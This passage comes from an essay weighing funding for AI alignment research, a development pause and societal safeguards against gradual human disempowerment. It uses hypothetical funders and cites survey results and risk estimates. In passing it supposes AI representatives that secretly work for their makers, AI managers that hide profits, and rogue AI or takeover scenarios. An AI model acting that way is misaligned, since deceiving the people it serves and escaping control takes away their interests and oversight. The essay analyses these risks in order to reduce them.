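So far, Maria and Paul have each bought a single programme, but real funders decide how much of each to buy. The first round of spending on a programme usually achieves more than later ones. Suppose that each further round achieves half as much as the one before. Paul would buy a pause, then alignment research, then safeguards, before buying a second round of anything. Maria would buy three rounds each of alignment research and a pause before any safeguards. Their first two purchases would be the same, though in a different order, and they would disagree about the third.

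Diminishing returns are a reason to fund whichever area has received the least money so far, which is probably work on gradual scenarios. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, while many other risks have only tens of people working on them. If 50 people work on gradual disempowerment, adding another 50 would double that field but would enlarge alignment and control by 5%.

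But investing in a small field is worthwhile only if its researchers can do something useful, and Kulveit and colleagues knew of no plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment. Another researcher might find one, or might spend several years trying to define what it means for a society to lose influence. For now, the field could probably make much better use of a few dozen more good researchers than of a sudden billion dollars.

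Alignment research may also be short of people. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that the risk of AI takeover is getting more attention but is still much more neglected than it should be. The money for safeguards needn't come from alignment research. A labour ministry that checked how often people overrule software would probably not have spent that money on making AI systems honest, and most of the statisticians it hired would not have become alignment researchers.

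The February 2026 survey gives a rough idea of how people in the field would shift its resources. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more effort to go into the risk of people using AI to take over, for example by setting up a permanent authoritarian state. Respondents overall leaned very slightly towards putting less effort into the risk of takeover by misaligned AI, mostly because of those who expected AGI later. When asked which kinds of work most needed significantly more resources, only 15% chose technical safety research, while advocacy and policy came near the top.

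That supports work on institutions, though not necessarily on gradual disempowerment. A commenter objected that the organisers had invited people who already shared many views and had given them widely read memos promoting work on human takeovers. An organiser replied that many had probably answered before reading the memos. The commenter also found the question ambiguous, since some respondents may have imagined dividing a fixed budget and others a growing one. A small preference for "less" could therefore just mean that respondents wanted other topics to grow faster.

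It is also unclear how to divide work on power between deliberate power grabs, gradual disempowerment and the incentives that Drago and Laine call the intelligence curse. *New 80k problem profile*, a post about extreme concentration of power, says nobody knows their relative importance. Many people work on measures that help with only one of the three. For instance, a ban on secret loyalties in military AI might prevent a coup but would not help the purchasing manager at the hammer company.

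### Should people act now or wait?

Davidson argues for leaving most work on gradual disempowerment until later. By the time an AI takeover or a coup becomes obvious, it may be too late to respond, and powerful AI systems or people will resist any attempt to stop them. Gradual disempowerment would give people time to see what was going wrong. They would understand the problem much better than anyone does today and could use more capable AI to solve it. If everyone were losing power, everyone would also have a strong reason to act.

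Many safeguards would probably be better if people designed them later. Suppose that safeguards would cut the risk of gradual disempowerment by 25% if people adopted them now, and by 50% if they waited ten years and learned from experience. Waiting would be worthwhile only if people had more than a 50% chance of still being able to adopt them, and the automation they were learning from could reduce that chance. It might be 90% if firms and governments still need most people's work, but 20% if automated companies supply most of the government's revenue by then.

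People might not learn as much as Davidson hopes, either. Wages could rise for years before they collapsed, and few organisations measure who makes decisions. In Davidson's own strongest case for the hypothesis, AI developers do less and less research into what people are losing because the results make them look bad. Ten years of waiting would then produce more evidence of AI's benefits but little evidence of its harms.

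Policy priorities also depend on how quickly disempowerment would happen. If Critch is right that most of the danger falls between 2030 and 2040, waiting ten years would use up most of the time available. If gradual disempowerment would take a century, people could wait longer and still have most of their influence.

Governments can act on some safeguards now and leave others until later. Measurement should start now because nobody can collect the missing data afterwards. An employer that wants to know in 2036 whether its reviewers have become worse at catching planted errors needs to have tested them in the 2020s. Governments should also act early on measures that they already know how to design and that depend heavily on people's present bargaining power, such as a public fund or a rule that police officers must be human.

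Davidson sketches a measure that would suit early action. The state could tax AI, give everyone some of the money, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. People would have an income that the government didn't have to renew every year. They would still depend on the state to protect their property, but a government would probably find it harder to seize millions of private accounts than to cut next year's payments.

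Governments could wait to charge firms for removing human sign-off, since the right amount depends on how much firms gain by removing it. A charge set today would probably have to change within a few years.

Acting early has risks, especially if aligned AI makes better decisions than people, as Davidson thinks it might. A constitutional ban on AI directors would be hard for lobbyists to remove, but for the same reason it might last for decades after it had stopped being useful. Governments could reduce this risk by making only a few protections hard to repeal and requiring legislators to review the others every few years.

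### Do the measures help or replace one another?

Two measures are complements if each makes the other more valuable, and substitutes if each makes the other less necessary. If the programmes work independently, together they lower Paul's risk by 9.0 points. Adding up his three gains gives about 10.6 points, which is too high because each programme can only reduce the risk that the others leave. To that extent, the programmes are weak substitutes.

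Safeguards and alignment research could still complement each other, because many safeguards rely on AI that does what people ask. An AI representative that secretly works for its maker doesn't protect the people it represents, and a public fund gains little from owning companies whose AI managers hide the profits. Suppose safeguards cut gradual risk by 40% if AI is reliably aligned and by 10% if it isn't. If the chance of reliable alignment is 50%, they cut the risk by 25% on average, as in the original example. If alignment research raises that chance to 70%, they cut it by 31%.

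People who are saved from a sudden catastrophe can still die in a gradual one. On Critch's figures, 35% of futures end in an early loss of control, 50% end later in gradual extinction, and humanity survives in the remaining 15%. If researchers eliminated the early danger, and the futures they saved faced the same odds afterwards, the chance of survival would rise only to about 23%. Eliminating the gradual danger alone would raise it to 65%, and eliminating both would raise it to 100%. The effect is small for Paul, who is much less pessimistic. On his figures, alignment research removes 2.4 percentage points of sudden risk, which would add only about 0.3 points of gradual risk.

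The two kinds of danger can also make each other worse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that institutions that depend on AI may protect people less well against a catastrophe, and that a catastrophe could speed up disempowerment. For instance, a country that had automated its power grid and retired its engineers would find it harder to switch off a rogue AI system. After a war or a pandemic, a government short of workers might give many jobs to AI and never return them to people. Safeguards that keep skilled people in important jobs might therefore reduce sudden risk by more than the 2% in the example.

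A pause could help both of the other programmes by giving them time. Carlsmith favours building the "brakes" now, so that governments can restrain AI development if they get stronger evidence that safety requires it. But a foundation that funded only a campaign for a halt would be relying on others to use the time well.

Some measures can partly replace others. If governments could keep a pause in place for as long as necessary, people would remain useful to employers and states, and many economic safeguards would become less urgent. If AI systems became so trustworthy that they helped everyone protect their own interests, people might need fewer laws to protect them. Neither outcome is certain enough to justify dropping safeguards, but someone who thinks either is likely should spend less on them.

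Maria expects almost all of the danger to be sudden, but she still has reason to support some safeguards. In the original example, safeguards do about 15% as much for her as alignment research at the same price. If a safeguard had the same benefit at a seventh of the cost, it would do at least as much for her per dollar as alignment research, so she should fund it. Banning AI systems from owning property might qualify, since hardly any business depends on it yet. Paying for thousands of extra judges probably would not, though Paul might well think them worth the money.
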